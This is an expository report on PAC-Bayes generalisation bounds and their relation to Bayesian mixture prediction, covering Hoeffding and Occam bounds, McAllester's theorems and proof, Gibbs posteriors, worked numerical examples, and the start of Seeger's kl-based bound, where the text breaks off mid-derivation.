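# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds and their relation to Bayesian mixture prediction

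## The learning problem and two assumptions about where data come from

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules learned from data will work on new data. Each theorem gives an upper limit on the weighted average error that a collection of prediction rules will make in future. The limit depends on the errors the rules made on past data and on how far the weights have moved from their values before the data arrived. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to the weights, which resemble the prior and posterior distributions of Bayesian statistics but don't have to obey Bayes' rule. The theory goes back to a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to theorems that David McAllester published soon afterwards.

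Bayesian mixture prediction has a similar setup, in which a forecaster puts a prior on a family of models, updates it by Bayes' rule, and averages the models' predictions with the updated weights. Much of the algebra is the same, but the two theories rest on different assumptions about where the data come from and support different conclusions.

### Loss, risk and the sample

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as an email, and y is its label, such as "spam". A learner starts with a sample of n examples. A hypothesis h is a rule that maps an input to a prediction, and H is the set of hypotheses under consideration. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while squared error is more common for numerical predictions. Losses in this report lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, because the simplest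 bounds require a bounded loss.

Write D for the probability distribution that generates the examples. Two averages matter:

R(h) = the expected loss of h on a new example from D (the risk)

r(h) = (1/n) × the sum of h's losses on the n examples in the sample (the empirical risk)

Under the 0-1 loss, R(h) is the long-run error rate and r(h) is the training error. The learner can compute r(h) but not R(h), because that requires knowing D. The difference R(h) − r(h) is the generalisation gap, and a hypothesis with a large gap has overfitted.

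A small gap is not enough for good prediction, since a hypothesis can be equally bad on old and new data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, so that 18 + 1 = 0. In the sample, an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The line f₁(x) = x and the cubic f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit all three points, but the line predicts that 0 goes to 0 and the cubic predicts that 0 goes to 9.

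There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this arithmetic. Nineteen of them pass through the three points, one for each possible value at 0, so a learner who allows them all learns nothing about the value at 0. Allowing only the 361 straight lines leaves f₁ alone, which helps if f₁ is the true function. If f₂ is the true function, no line agrees with it on more than 3 of the 19 inputs, so even the best line has a risk of 16/19, about 84%, when all inputs are equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues also construct a class of 361 cubics that contains f₂, and with that class the situation is exactly reversed. Small classes protect against overfitting, but the three data points don't determine which small class to use.

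Excess risk makes this trade-off exact. Let R* be the lowest risk that any rule at all could achieve on D, and let h° be the best hypothesis in H. Then

R(h) − R* = [R(h) − R(h°)] + [R(h°) − R*]

The first bracket is the estimation error, the extra error from picking h when H contained something better. The second is the approximation error, the extra error from restricting the choice to H. Suppose f₂ is the true function. If H is the set of straight lines, the approximation error is 84%. If H is the set of all cubics, the approximation error is zero, but a learner who picks at random among the 19 that fit will pick a wrong one 18 times in 19. Each wrong one errs on 16 of the 19 inputs, so the expected estimation error is about 80%.

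Authors measure "excess risk" against different benchmarks, so the term is hard to interpret unless the benchmark is stated. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, subtract the risk of the best hypothesis in the class when they discuss PAC-Bayes, leaving only the estimation error. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, subtract the loss that would remain if one knew the parameters of the model behind the data, and call the result the minimum excess risk.

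### Probably approximately correct

The phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC) comes from Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s. A PAC bound guarantees that R(h) ≤ r(h) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the margin ε. Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that Valiant considered problems in which some hypothesis makes no errors, so the "correct" risk was 0 and the learner's risk came close to it.

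The probability is over the draw of the sample. For a hypothesis picked in advance, R(h) is fixed and r(h) varies with the sample. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails, and the learner can't tell from the sample alone whether it is one of these.

For a hypothesis picked before seeing the data, Alquier derives the margin in a few lines. The n losses are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded independent quantities, states that for any t > 0 the average of exp(tn[R(h) − r(h)]) over samples is at most exp(nt²/8). A positive quantity can't often be much larger than its average (this is Markov's inequality), so the chance that R(h) − r(h) exceeds s is at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). The choice t = 4s makes this smallest, at exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ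 and solving for s gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The derivation fails for a hypothesis that the learner chose because it fitted the sample. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label every input by tossing a fair coin, and the sample has ten examples. Any one classifier gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. In that case, a learner who picks the classifier with the lowest training error will report an empirical risk of 0 for a rule whose risk is 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each classifier separately, but a gap this large, though rare for any one classifier, is likely for the one that fits the sample best.

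The standard repair is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If H has M hypotheses and each may fail with probability δ/M, the total chance of any failure is at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/M in the margin gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M hypotheses at once,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

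Because the inequality now holds for every hypothesis simultaneously, the learner may choose among them by any method, including empirical risk minimisation, which takes the one with the lowest r(h). The extra ln M term comes from requiring the inequality to hold for all of them at once. It grows slowly, since squaring the number of hypotheses only doubles it, but it has to stay small compared with n. In this form, the bound is useless for an infinite set, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights. The term is also the same for every hypothesis, however plausible each one seemed beforehand. PAC-Bayes bounds address both problems.

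Alquier distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. An empirical bound has only computable quantities on its right-hand side, so it gives a number, such as "risk at most 0.12 with probability 0.99". An oracle bound compares the learner's risk with the best risk available in H. It gives no number because that best risk is unknown, but it shows how quickly the estimation error shrinks as n grows, which a single value like 0.12 does not show.

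### Priors, posteriors and KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes prior π is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the learner fixes before seeing the data. A PAC-Bayes posterior ρ is any distribution over hypotheses that the learner settles on afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far ρ has moved from π:

KL(ρ‖π) = the sum over h of ρ(h) × ln( ρ(h) / π(h) )

For two hypotheses with a prior π of (0.5, 0.5) and a posterior ρ of (0.9, 0.1), the KL divergence of ρ from π is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite when ρ gives positive probability to a hypothesis that has zero probability under π.

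If π is uniform over M hypotheses and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence KL(ρ‖π) is ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound. A posterior that spreads its weight more widely has a smaller divergence, and the same formula works for infinite sets, with an integral in place of the sum. McAllester and his successors could therefore replace ln M with KL(ρ‖π).

These definitions don't use Bayes' rule. A Bayesian prior expresses a belief about which model generated the data, and the Bayes posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, the probability that each model gives to the data, and rescaled to sum to 1. A PAC-Bayes prior need not express anyone's belief. *PAC-Bayesian Treatment Allocation Under Budget Constraints* (2022) notes that it is often uniform or a normal distribution centred at zero, and that the posterior need not be proportional to a likelihood.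 In practice, the posterior often comes from minimising a generalisation bound, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out. A poor prior makes the bound loose, because posteriors that favour good hypotheses will have a large divergence from it, but the bound still holds.

The only strict requirement on π is that it be chosen before the learner sees the sample. Otherwise, the learner could find the hypotheses that fit the sample well and use the same distribution concentrated on them as both prior and posterior. The KL divergence would then be zero, even if those hypotheses fit only by chance.

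### Three ways to predict from a posterior

The Gibbs predictor turns a distribution ρ over hypotheses into predictions by drawing a fresh hypothesis from ρ for each new input and using its output. Its risk, which the classical PAC-Bayes theorems bound, is the ρ-weighted average of the hypotheses' individual risks. Few people want such a predictor in practice. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient shouldn't get a different answer each time the software runs.

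The mixture predictor averages the hypotheses' predictions with weights ρ and is deterministic. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses predict 2 and 4, and the true value is 3. Under squared loss (which can fall outside the 0-to-1 range here), the Gibbs predictor always has a loss of 1, while the mixture predicts 3 and has a loss of 0. The difference of 1 is the variance of the two predictions. Futami and colleagues use the general form of this identity, in which the hypotheses' average squared loss equals the squared loss of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions.

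For classification, where labels can't be averaged, the natural counterpart is the majority vote, which outputs the label with the most posterior weight. If three equally weighted classifiers each err on a different third of the inputs, the Gibbs predictor has a risk of 1/3 and the vote is always right. The vote can also do worse than the Gibbs predictor, but its risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. Whenever the vote is wrong, classifiers with at least half the posterior weight are wrong, so the Gibbs predictor errs on those inputs with probability at least 1/2. *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) uses this argument.

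### A fixed coin and a random coin

Everything above took the distribution D as given. PAC-Bayes and Bayesian learning understand this differently, and coin tosses are enough to show how.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2, but the learner doesn't know this. If the first toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the second is still 1/2, because the learner's ignorance has no effect on the coin. These tosses are unconditionally i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution.

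Now suppose someone draws the bias p uniformly from between 0 and 1, then tosses that same coin repeatedly. The tosses are independent given p but dependent when p is unknown, as the textbook chapter *Independence, Revisited* shows. The chance of a head on the first toss is the average of p, which is 1/2. The chance of two heads is the average of p², which is 1/3, whereas two independent tosses with those odds would give 1/4. After a first head, the chance of a second is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, because the first head is evidence that p is high. Data like these, which are independent only once a random parameter is known, are called conditionally i.i.d. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a more extreme example with two equally likely coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. There, one head raises the chance of the next from 50% to 82%.

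A learner facing the fixed coin can still put a uniform prior on its bias and apply Bayes' rule, which gives a probability of 2/3 for heads after the first head. This is the true chance for the random coin, given what the learner has seen, but for the fixed coin it is only the output of a learning rule and is off by 1/6. PAC-Bayes addresses questions such as how well that rule does for every possible fixed coin, without assuming that the coin was drawn from the prior.

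In Xu and Raginsky's Bayesian setting, the data come from a generative model, which is a known family of distributions with a prior over its parameters, and the predictors are almost unrestricted. They contrast this with PAC-Bayes, where the data distribution is completely unknown and the hypotheses are restricted instead. The Bayesian excess risk therefore has no approximation error unless the family or the prior is misspecified. Futami and colleagues call the assumption of a correct model and an exact Bayes posterior "clearly impractical". That seems fair for neural networks, but the criticism applies less to a physicist with a well-tested model of the instrument.

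A bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every fixed distribution also holds when the distribution is itself drawn at random, provided R means the risk under the distribution actually drawn. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore remains valid under conditional independence. The converse does not hold, because a result that averages over random coins may be badly wrong for a particular coin.

### A numerical case

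The next sections compare bounds on a single example, with data that are unconditionally i.i.d. There are n = 1,000 examples, the loss is the 0-1 loss, and δ = 0.05. H contains 1,484 classifiers, and the prior π is uniform over them. After seeing the sample, the learner keeps ten classifiers, each with 50 mistakes on the sample (a training error of 5%), and makes ρ uniform over those ten. Each of the ten has gone from a weight of 1/1,484 to a weight of 1/10, so

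KL(ρ‖π) = 10 × (1/10) × ln(1,484/10) = ln 148.4 ≈ 5.0

A posterior concentrated on just one of the ten would have a divergence of ln 1,484 ≈ 7.3.

Bayes' rule would not generally produce this ρ. Under a model in which the true classifier's labels are flipped 5% of the time, each extra mistake divides a classifier's weight by 19 (0.95/0.05). A classifier with 51 mistakes would have a nineteenth of the weight of one with 50, whereas the learner here gives it no weight.

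For one classifier picked in advance, the tools above give a margin of √(3.0/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so 5% training error would guarantee a risk of at most 8.9%. But the learner picked the ten after seeing the data, so we need the union bound, which widens the margin to √((7.3 + 3.0)/2,000), or 7.2 points. With 95% confidence, all ten classifiers, and hence the Gibbs predictor that draws from them, have a risk of at most 12.2%. A PAC-Bayes bound is worth using here only if it is lower than that.

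## 1997 to 2003: McAllester's theorems

The union bound adds the same ln M for every hypothesis and gives no guarantee for an infinite set. The work that removed both limits began with the physicist David MacKay's conjecture that models with high evidence also predict new data well. A model's evidence is the probability it gives to the observed data after averaging over its prior, and Bayesians use it to compare models. According to Shawe-Taylor, in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) gave the first formal link between evidence and prediction of new data in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*.

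Shawe-Taylor and Williamson bounded the risk using the version space, the set of hypotheses that make no mistakes on the sample. If each hypothesis is a point in a parameter space, the version space is a region that shrinks as examples are added. The bound depends on the volume of a sphere that fits inside this region, and a larger sphere gives a tighter bound. When labels contain no noise, a hypothesis gives the observed labels probability 1 if it fits them all and 0 otherwise, so the evidence is exactly the prior weight of the version space. The sphere is a proxy for that weight, but a poor one when the region is long and thin, because such a region can have a large volume and still hold only a small sphere. The bound also depends on the number of dimensions.

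The proof used a framework called luckiness, in which the complexity of a hypothesis may depend on the sample. Its inventors conceded in the 1997 technical report that a Bayesian might call luckiness "just a complicated way of encoding a prior", a remark quoted in Herbrich and Graepel's *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*.

*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) made the prior explicit. Its aim, restated in the journal version (McAllester, 1999), was to let a learner use an informative prior and still have a guarantee for every i.i.d. source of data. Bayesian methods can use any knowledge of the problem, but they rely on assumptions that PAC bounds do not need. McAllester cites 1995 experiments by Michael Kearns and others in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when those assumptions failed.

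### A separate margin for each hypothesis

The simplest of these theorems needs only a small change to the union bound. Suppose H is countable, so that one can list its members, possibly without end. For a single hypothesis picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (McAllester uses the name "Chernoff bound") gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ′)/2n), where δ′ is the chance of failure. The ordinary union bound allots the same δ′ = δ/M to each of M hypotheses. McAllester allots δ′ = π(h)δ to hypothesis h instead. The prior probabilities sum to 1, so the total chance of any failure is still at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h at once,

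R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Many authors call this the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. A code that gives shorter codewords to more probable hypotheses needs about log₂(1/π(h)) bits to encode h, so ln(1/π(h)) is proportional to the length of h's description. A learner can pick the hypothesis with the lowest right-hand side, accepting a few more training errors in exchange for a shorter description.

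With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a hypothesis with prior probability 1/2 and 9.2 points for one with prior probability one in a million. The inequality holds even for a bad prior, since the derivation assumes no relation between π and the distribution that generates the data.

Andrew Barron had proved a similar result in 1991. McAllester (2003) points out in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that Barron's result bounds the expected risk in terms of the hypotheses' unknown true risks, so a learner can't compute it. A learner can compute the Occam bound from the sample alone, and the bound also holds when the learner has searched only part of H, as is usual with a large class.

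The bound fails for continuous hypothesis classes. If π is a normal distribution over the weights of a network, each exact setting of the weights has prior probability zero, so ln(1/π(h)) is infinite.

### The 1998 theorem: weighing a whole region

A region of a continuous class can have positive prior probability even though each point in it has none. McAllester's 1998 theorem is about such regions. Take any subset U of the version space with prior probability π(U) > 0, and let ρ be the prior restricted to U and rescaled to sum to 1. Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (1999), in *Bayesian Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, state the theorem in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all such subsets at once, the Gibbs predictor that draws from ρ has

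risk ≤ ( ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n + 1 ) / n

If U holds 1% of the prior weight, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 4.6 + 3.0 + 13.8 + 1 = 22.4, and the risk is at most about 2.2%. The number of parameters affects the bound only through π(U). When U is the whole version space, π(U) is the evidence of a noise-free model, so the theorem gives MacKay's conjecture as an inequality, without an intermediate argument about a sphere.

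The denominator here is n, rather than the square root of 2n as in the Occam bound, because sampling noise is much smaller at zero error. A hypothesis with a risk of 2% gets 1,000 independent examples right with probability 0.98 to the power 1,000, which is less than two in a billion, so making no errors on the sample is strong evidence of a low risk. The theorem covers only hypotheses that make no errors on the sample.

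Herbrich and Graepel applied the theorem to a single linear classifier. They took a ball of similar classifiers around it, small enough to stay inside the version space, whose majority vote agrees with the central classifier on every input. The vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk, so the theorem bounds the risk of the central classifier. Under a uniform prior, the weight of the ball depends on the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. An earlier bound by Shawe-Taylor and others grows with the inverse square of this gap, while the new one grows only with the logarithm of the inverse. But the logarithm is multiplied by the number of dimensions or by n, whichever is smaller. With as many dimensions as examples, the bound falls below 100% only if the gap, measured as a fraction of the length of the examples, exceeds about 0.9.

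### Theorem 1 of the 2003 paper

McAllester next dropped the condition that the hypotheses fit the sample perfectly, and allowed any posterior, not only the prior restricted to a subset of hypotheses and rescaled. The result appeared in the conference paper *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) and in its final form in the 2003 paper, where McAllester credits Robert Schapire with simplifying and strengthening it.

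Write R(ρ) for the risk of the Gibbs predictor, the ρ-weighted average of R(h), and r(ρ) for the same average of r(h). For any prior π on any class, countable or not, and any loss between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors ρ at once,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) )

If ρ puts all its weight on one hypothesis h in a countable class, KL(ρ‖π) is ln(1/π(h)) and the formula reduces to the Occam bound, apart from the added ln n + 2 and the denominator 2n − 1. If ρ is the prior restricted to U, the divergence is ln(1/π(U)), as in the 1998 theorem.

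The proof has four steps. It works with the size of the gap for each hypothesis, Δ(h) = |R(h) − r(h)|.

The proof starts by bounding an exponential moment, meaning the average of an exponential, for one hypothesis h chosen in advance. The two-sided Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that the gap Δ(h) is at least x by 2exp(−2nx²). Large gaps are so rare that exp((2n − 1)Δ(h)²) has a modest average over samples, even though it is enormous when the gap is large. That average equals 1 plus the integral, over x from 0 upwards, of the derivative of exp((2n − 1)x²) times the probability that Δ(h) is at least x. The derivative is 2(2n − 1)x·exp((2n − 1)x²), so by Hoeffding's bound the product is at most 4(2n − 1)x·exp(−x²), which integrates to 2(2n − 1). The average is therefore at most 4n − 1, and McAllester gets 4n by a slightly different calculation. With 2n in place of 2n − 1, the two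 exponentials would cancel and the integral of the bound would be infinite.

Next comes Markov's inequality. The moment bound holds for each h, so it also holds after averaging over h with weights π. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner has drawn a sample for which

the π-average of exp((2n − 1)Δ(h)²) ≤ 4n/δ

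No posterior has come in so far. The inequality is a property of the sample and the prior, and δ is already spent.

The third step, the change of measure, turns this statement about π into one about ρ. For any function φ on hypotheses, and any ρ,

ρ-average of φ ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln( π-average of exp(φ) )

Put φ(h) = (2n − 1)Δ(h)². The logarithm on the right is then at most ln(4n/δ), and dividing by 2n − 1 gives

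ρ-average of Δ(h)² ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4n/δ)) / (2n − 1)

By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The ρ-average of Δ(h) is therefore at most the square root of the right-hand side, and R(ρ) − r(ρ) is at most the ρ-average of Δ(h). McAllester completes the proof by rounding ln(4n) up to ln n + 2, since ln 4 is about 1.4.

### Why the bound holds for every posterior

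Probabilists know the change-of-measure inequality as part of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Shawe-Taylor (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*, gives a short proof. Multiplying and dividing by ρ(h) shows that the π-average of exp(φ) is at least the ρ-average of (π/ρ)·exp(φ). By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this ρ-average is at least the ρ-average of φ − ln(ρ/π), which equals the ρ-average of φ minus KL(ρ‖π). Moving the divergence to the other side gives the inequality. McAllester's own proof was longer and used a constrained maximisation. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, replaced it with a much simpler one based on convex duality.

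The two hypotheses from the introduction have π = (0.5, 0.5), ρ = (0.9, 0.1) and a divergence of 0.37. If φ is 2 for the first hypothesis and 0 for the second, the left side of the inequality, the ρ-average of φ, is 1.80. The π-average of exp(φ) is (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19, whose logarithm is 1.43, so the right side is 0.37 + 1.43 = 1.80. The two sides agree to two decimals because ρ is close to the weights that give exact equality. Those weights are proportional to π(h)·exp(φ(h)), which here gives 0.88 and 0.12. Swapping the two values of φ lowers the left side to 0.20 and leaves the right side at 1.80.

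The logarithm depends on the prior and the sample but not on ρ, and Markov's inequality has already bounded it. The learner's choice of ρ affects only the KL term, which the learner can compute. If the Markov step holds on a sample, the rest of the proof is algebra that holds for every ρ, however the learner chose it and however many posteriors the learner tried first. The union bound gets a similar result by dividing δ among the hypotheses, which is impossible for a continuous class in which each hypothesis has zero prior weight.

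The proof uses the assumptions of independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) examples and a bounded loss only to bound the exponential moment, through Hoeffding's inequality. Given a bound on the same moment for dependent data or an unbounded loss, the rest of the proof is unchanged. Shawe-Taylor makes a related point about a more general version of the theorem, which holds without i.i.d. data, although the specific bounds that follow from it do not.

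The proof uses the prior π to turn the moment bound for each hypothesis into a bound on the π-average, and this step is valid only if π is the same for every sample. Suppose the sample has 40 examples and H contains ten trillion classifiers that label by tossing fair coins. Almost certainly at least one of them labels all 40 correctly, which gives it a gap of 1/2. If the learner puts all of π on that classifier after seeing the sample, the π-average is exp(79/4), or about 380 million. For a prior fixed in advance, the mean of the π-average over samples is at most 4n = 160.

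### The best posterior for the bound

Since Theorem 1 holds for all posteriors at once, a learner can choose the ρ that makes the right-hand side smallest. McAllester worked out its form for a finite class. Write K for ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2, so that the quantity to minimise is

r(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + K) / (2n − 1) )

At the best ρ, moving a little weight from one hypothesis to another can't lower this, so its derivative with respect to ρ(h) must be the same for every h. The derivative of r(ρ) is r(h), and the derivative of KL(ρ‖π) is ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + 1. With λ = 2√((2n − 1)(KL(ρ‖π) + K)), the condition becomes

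r(h) + (ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + 1)/λ = the same constant for all h

Solving for ρ(h) gives

ρ(h) = π(h)·exp(−λ r(h)) / Z

where Z rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is a Gibbs posterior, named after the distribution in statistical physics that weights states by the exponential of minus their energy. Every hypothesis with some prior weight keeps some posterior weight, because the derivative of the KL term is minus infinity at ρ(h) = 0, and moving a tiny amount of weight there always lowers the bound. The formula doesn't settle λ, which depends on the divergence of the very posterior that it defines. McAllester warns that several values of λ may satisfy the equation and that the bound may have several local minima.

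Like the Gibbs posterior, a Bayes posterior is proportional to the prior times a factor that increases with fit. In the introduction's model, where each label is flipped with probability 5%, each extra mistake divides a classifier's weight by 19 under the Bayes posterior and by exp(λ/n) under the Gibbs posterior. For the 1,484 classifiers with n = 1,000, the divergence is between 0 and 7.3, which puts λ between 308 and 392 and exp(λ/n) between 1.36 and 1.48. A Bayesian would use a factor that small only if they believed that 40% to 42% of labels were wrong. The learner in the example need not believe this, because the factor comes from n, δ and the divergence rather than from an assumption about noise.

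A Bayesian's factor of 19 per mistake also stays fixed as the sample grows, so the posterior from earlier data can serve as the prior for new data. McAllester's λ grows only roughly with the square root of n, so the factor per mistake shrinks towards 1, and updating the best posterior for 999 examples on one more doesn't give the best posterior for 1,000. Catoni later treated λ as a parameter in its own right.

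A posterior simpler than the Gibbs posterior can give nearly as good a bound. McAllester restricts the prior to hypotheses whose training error lies in a band of width 1/n and rescales it, much as in the 1998 theorem. If the band is in the right place, the bound exceeds the best possible value by at most 1/n, plus the effect of an additional ln n under the square root. The proof assumes that the loss varies continuously with the parameters, which rules out the 0-1 loss in most cases.

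### The 1,484 classifiers

In the numerical case, the learner spreads ρ evenly over ten classifiers with a training error of 5%, and KL(ρ‖π) is 5.0. Theorem 1 gives

0.05 + √( (5.0 + 3.0 + 6.9 + 2) / 1,999 ) = 0.05 + 0.092 = 0.142

Under a uniform prior, the Occam bound is the ordinary union bound, which gave 12.2%, so Theorem 1 gives a weaker guarantee here despite being more general. Spreading the weight over ten classifiers reduces the divergence by ln 10 = 2.3, from 7.3 to 5.0, but the ln n + 2 in Theorem 1 adds 8.9.

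The Occam bound also covers more than Theorem 1. It holds for each of the ten classifiers separately, so it would still apply if the learner used only one of them. Theorem 1 bounds only their average error, and an average of 14.2% is consistent with nine classifiers at 9% and one at 61%. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) stress this limit of McAllester's results in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*.

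Theorem 1 is tighter than the Occam bound when the learner can spread the weight over enough hypotheses that fit about equally well. With a uniform prior, spreading the weight equally over k hypotheses lowers the divergence by ln k, which exceeds the theorem's extra ln n + 2 once k is more than about 7.4 times n. For 1,000 examples that is roughly 7,400 hypotheses, more than the 1,484 in the class. Even if all 1,484 had a training error of 5%, so that ρ equalled π and the divergence vanished, Theorem 1 would give 12.7%. For a class of ten million hypotheses, of which one million have a training error of 5%, the Occam bound gives 14.8% and Theorem 1 gives 13.4%. McAllester had classes like this in mind, such as the exponentially many ways of pruning one large decision tree, many of which make nearly the same number of mistakes. For continuous classes the Occam bound is infinite, while Theorem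 1 can still be finite.

Part of the overhead comes from the proof. In the version that Shawe-Taylor presents, ln(2√n/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2, and 2n replaces 2n − 1. The bound for the ten classifiers is then 12.8%, still slightly worse than the Occam bound, but spreading the weight over 64 equally good classifiers would make it better than the Occam bound.

Theorem 1 is also loose when errors are rare, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much sampling noise at 0% error as at 50%. For a region with 1% of the prior weight and no training errors, Theorem 1 gives a bound of 9.1%, and the 1998 theorem gives 2.2%. Matthias Seeger's bound, which uses a more exact measure of the gap between training error and true error, gives less than 1.5%.

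### Drawing or averaging

McAllester calls the Gibbs predictor stochastic model selection, to distinguish it from model selection, which picks one model, and model averaging, which takes the majority vote. Theorem 1 applies to stochastic model selection, but the practical interest lay in averaging. McAllester's example is language modelling for speech recognition, where engineers estimated a word's probability from the two words before it and blended in estimates based on one previous word and on none. This blend, called smoothing, amounts to a Bayesian mixture over an exponential number of smaller models. Selecting a single model by description length gave a much smaller model that performed quite badly.

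For mixtures that predict probabilities, guarantees without a true prior already existed. A Bayesian mixture gives any sequence of observations at least π(f) times the probability that model f gives it. If the mixture predicts the sequence one item at a time, its total log loss therefore exceeds that of f by at most ln(1/π(f)), whatever the source of the data. McAllester cites theorems of this kind by Olivier Catoni and Yuhong Yang. For data from a distribution g, they limit the expected KL divergence of g from the averaged prediction to the smallest value, over all models f, of

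ln(1/π(f))/n + KL(g‖f)

This is similar to the Occam bound and does not assume that g resembles anything in the prior. But it bounds an expectation in terms of unknown quantities, and like the Occam bound it gives no useful bound for a continuous class. Yang bounded the squared error of the averaged probabilities when predicting a label from an input. McAllester notes that this bound does not show that the average's loss approaches the best model's loss as the data grows, even in a finite class.

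Doubling the bound for a random draw gives a guarantee for the majority vote, but in the numerical example this raises the bound from 14.2% to 28.4%. Intuitively, averaging should do better than a random draw, because it cancels some of the errors that a draw would make. McAllester expected this but could not prove a better bound for averaging. The 2003 paper leaves the question open, and Ron Meir and Tong Zhang took it up.

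## 2001 to 2004: Seeger's bound and its first test on real data

While the question of averaging stayed open, John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened the guarantee for a randomly drawn classifier. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality, which makes McAllester's Theorem 1 loose when errors are rare. If a classifier picked in advance makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits its risk to 3.9% at δ = 0.05. But a classifier with a risk above 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes, so the limit can be about thirteen times lower.

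If a fixed classifier has risk R, the number of mistakes it makes on n examples behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The spread depends on R. Over 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the training error is 1.6 points if the risk is 50% and 0.4 points if it is 2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for every R, so it has to allow for the widest spread.

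When the error is moderate, the square-root formula is only slightly looser than an exact calculation. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is wrong on 38 days out of 100. The square-root formula puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and an exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. Near zero error, Langford points out, the exact calculation improves the rate at which the bound shrinks with n, not only a constant factor.

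### The divergence between two coins

The repair is to measure the gap between r and R by the KL divergence between two coins, one with heads probability r and the other with heads probability R:

kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

The lowercase kl distinguishes it from KL(ρ‖π), the divergence between distributions over hypotheses. By the Chernoff bound, if a coin lands heads with probability R and r is below R, the chance that the fraction of heads in n tosses is r or less is at most exp(−n kl(r‖R)).

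The divergence for a five-point gap therefore depends on where the gap lies. It is 0.0050 between 45% and 50%, 0.0167 between 5% and 10%, and 0.0513 between 0% and 5%. With 1,000 examples, these values limit the chance of such a sample to about one in 150, less than one in ten million, and about 5 in 10²³, respectively. Hoeffding's inequality uses 2(R − r)², which is 0.005 in all three cases.

### Seeger's form and Maurer's constant

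Langford and Seeger proved the new theorem in a technical report in 2001. In the same year Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, still used McAllester's square-root form as a step towards a bound for weighted votes. The best-known statement is that of Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. For the 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors ρ at once,

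kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / n

The proof follows the same route as McAllester's, with a different quantity in the exponential moment. For a fixed hypothesis h, we need the average over samples of exp(n kl(r(h)‖R(h))). Suppose h makes k mistakes. The exponential is then

(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / ( R^k (1 − R)^(n−k) )

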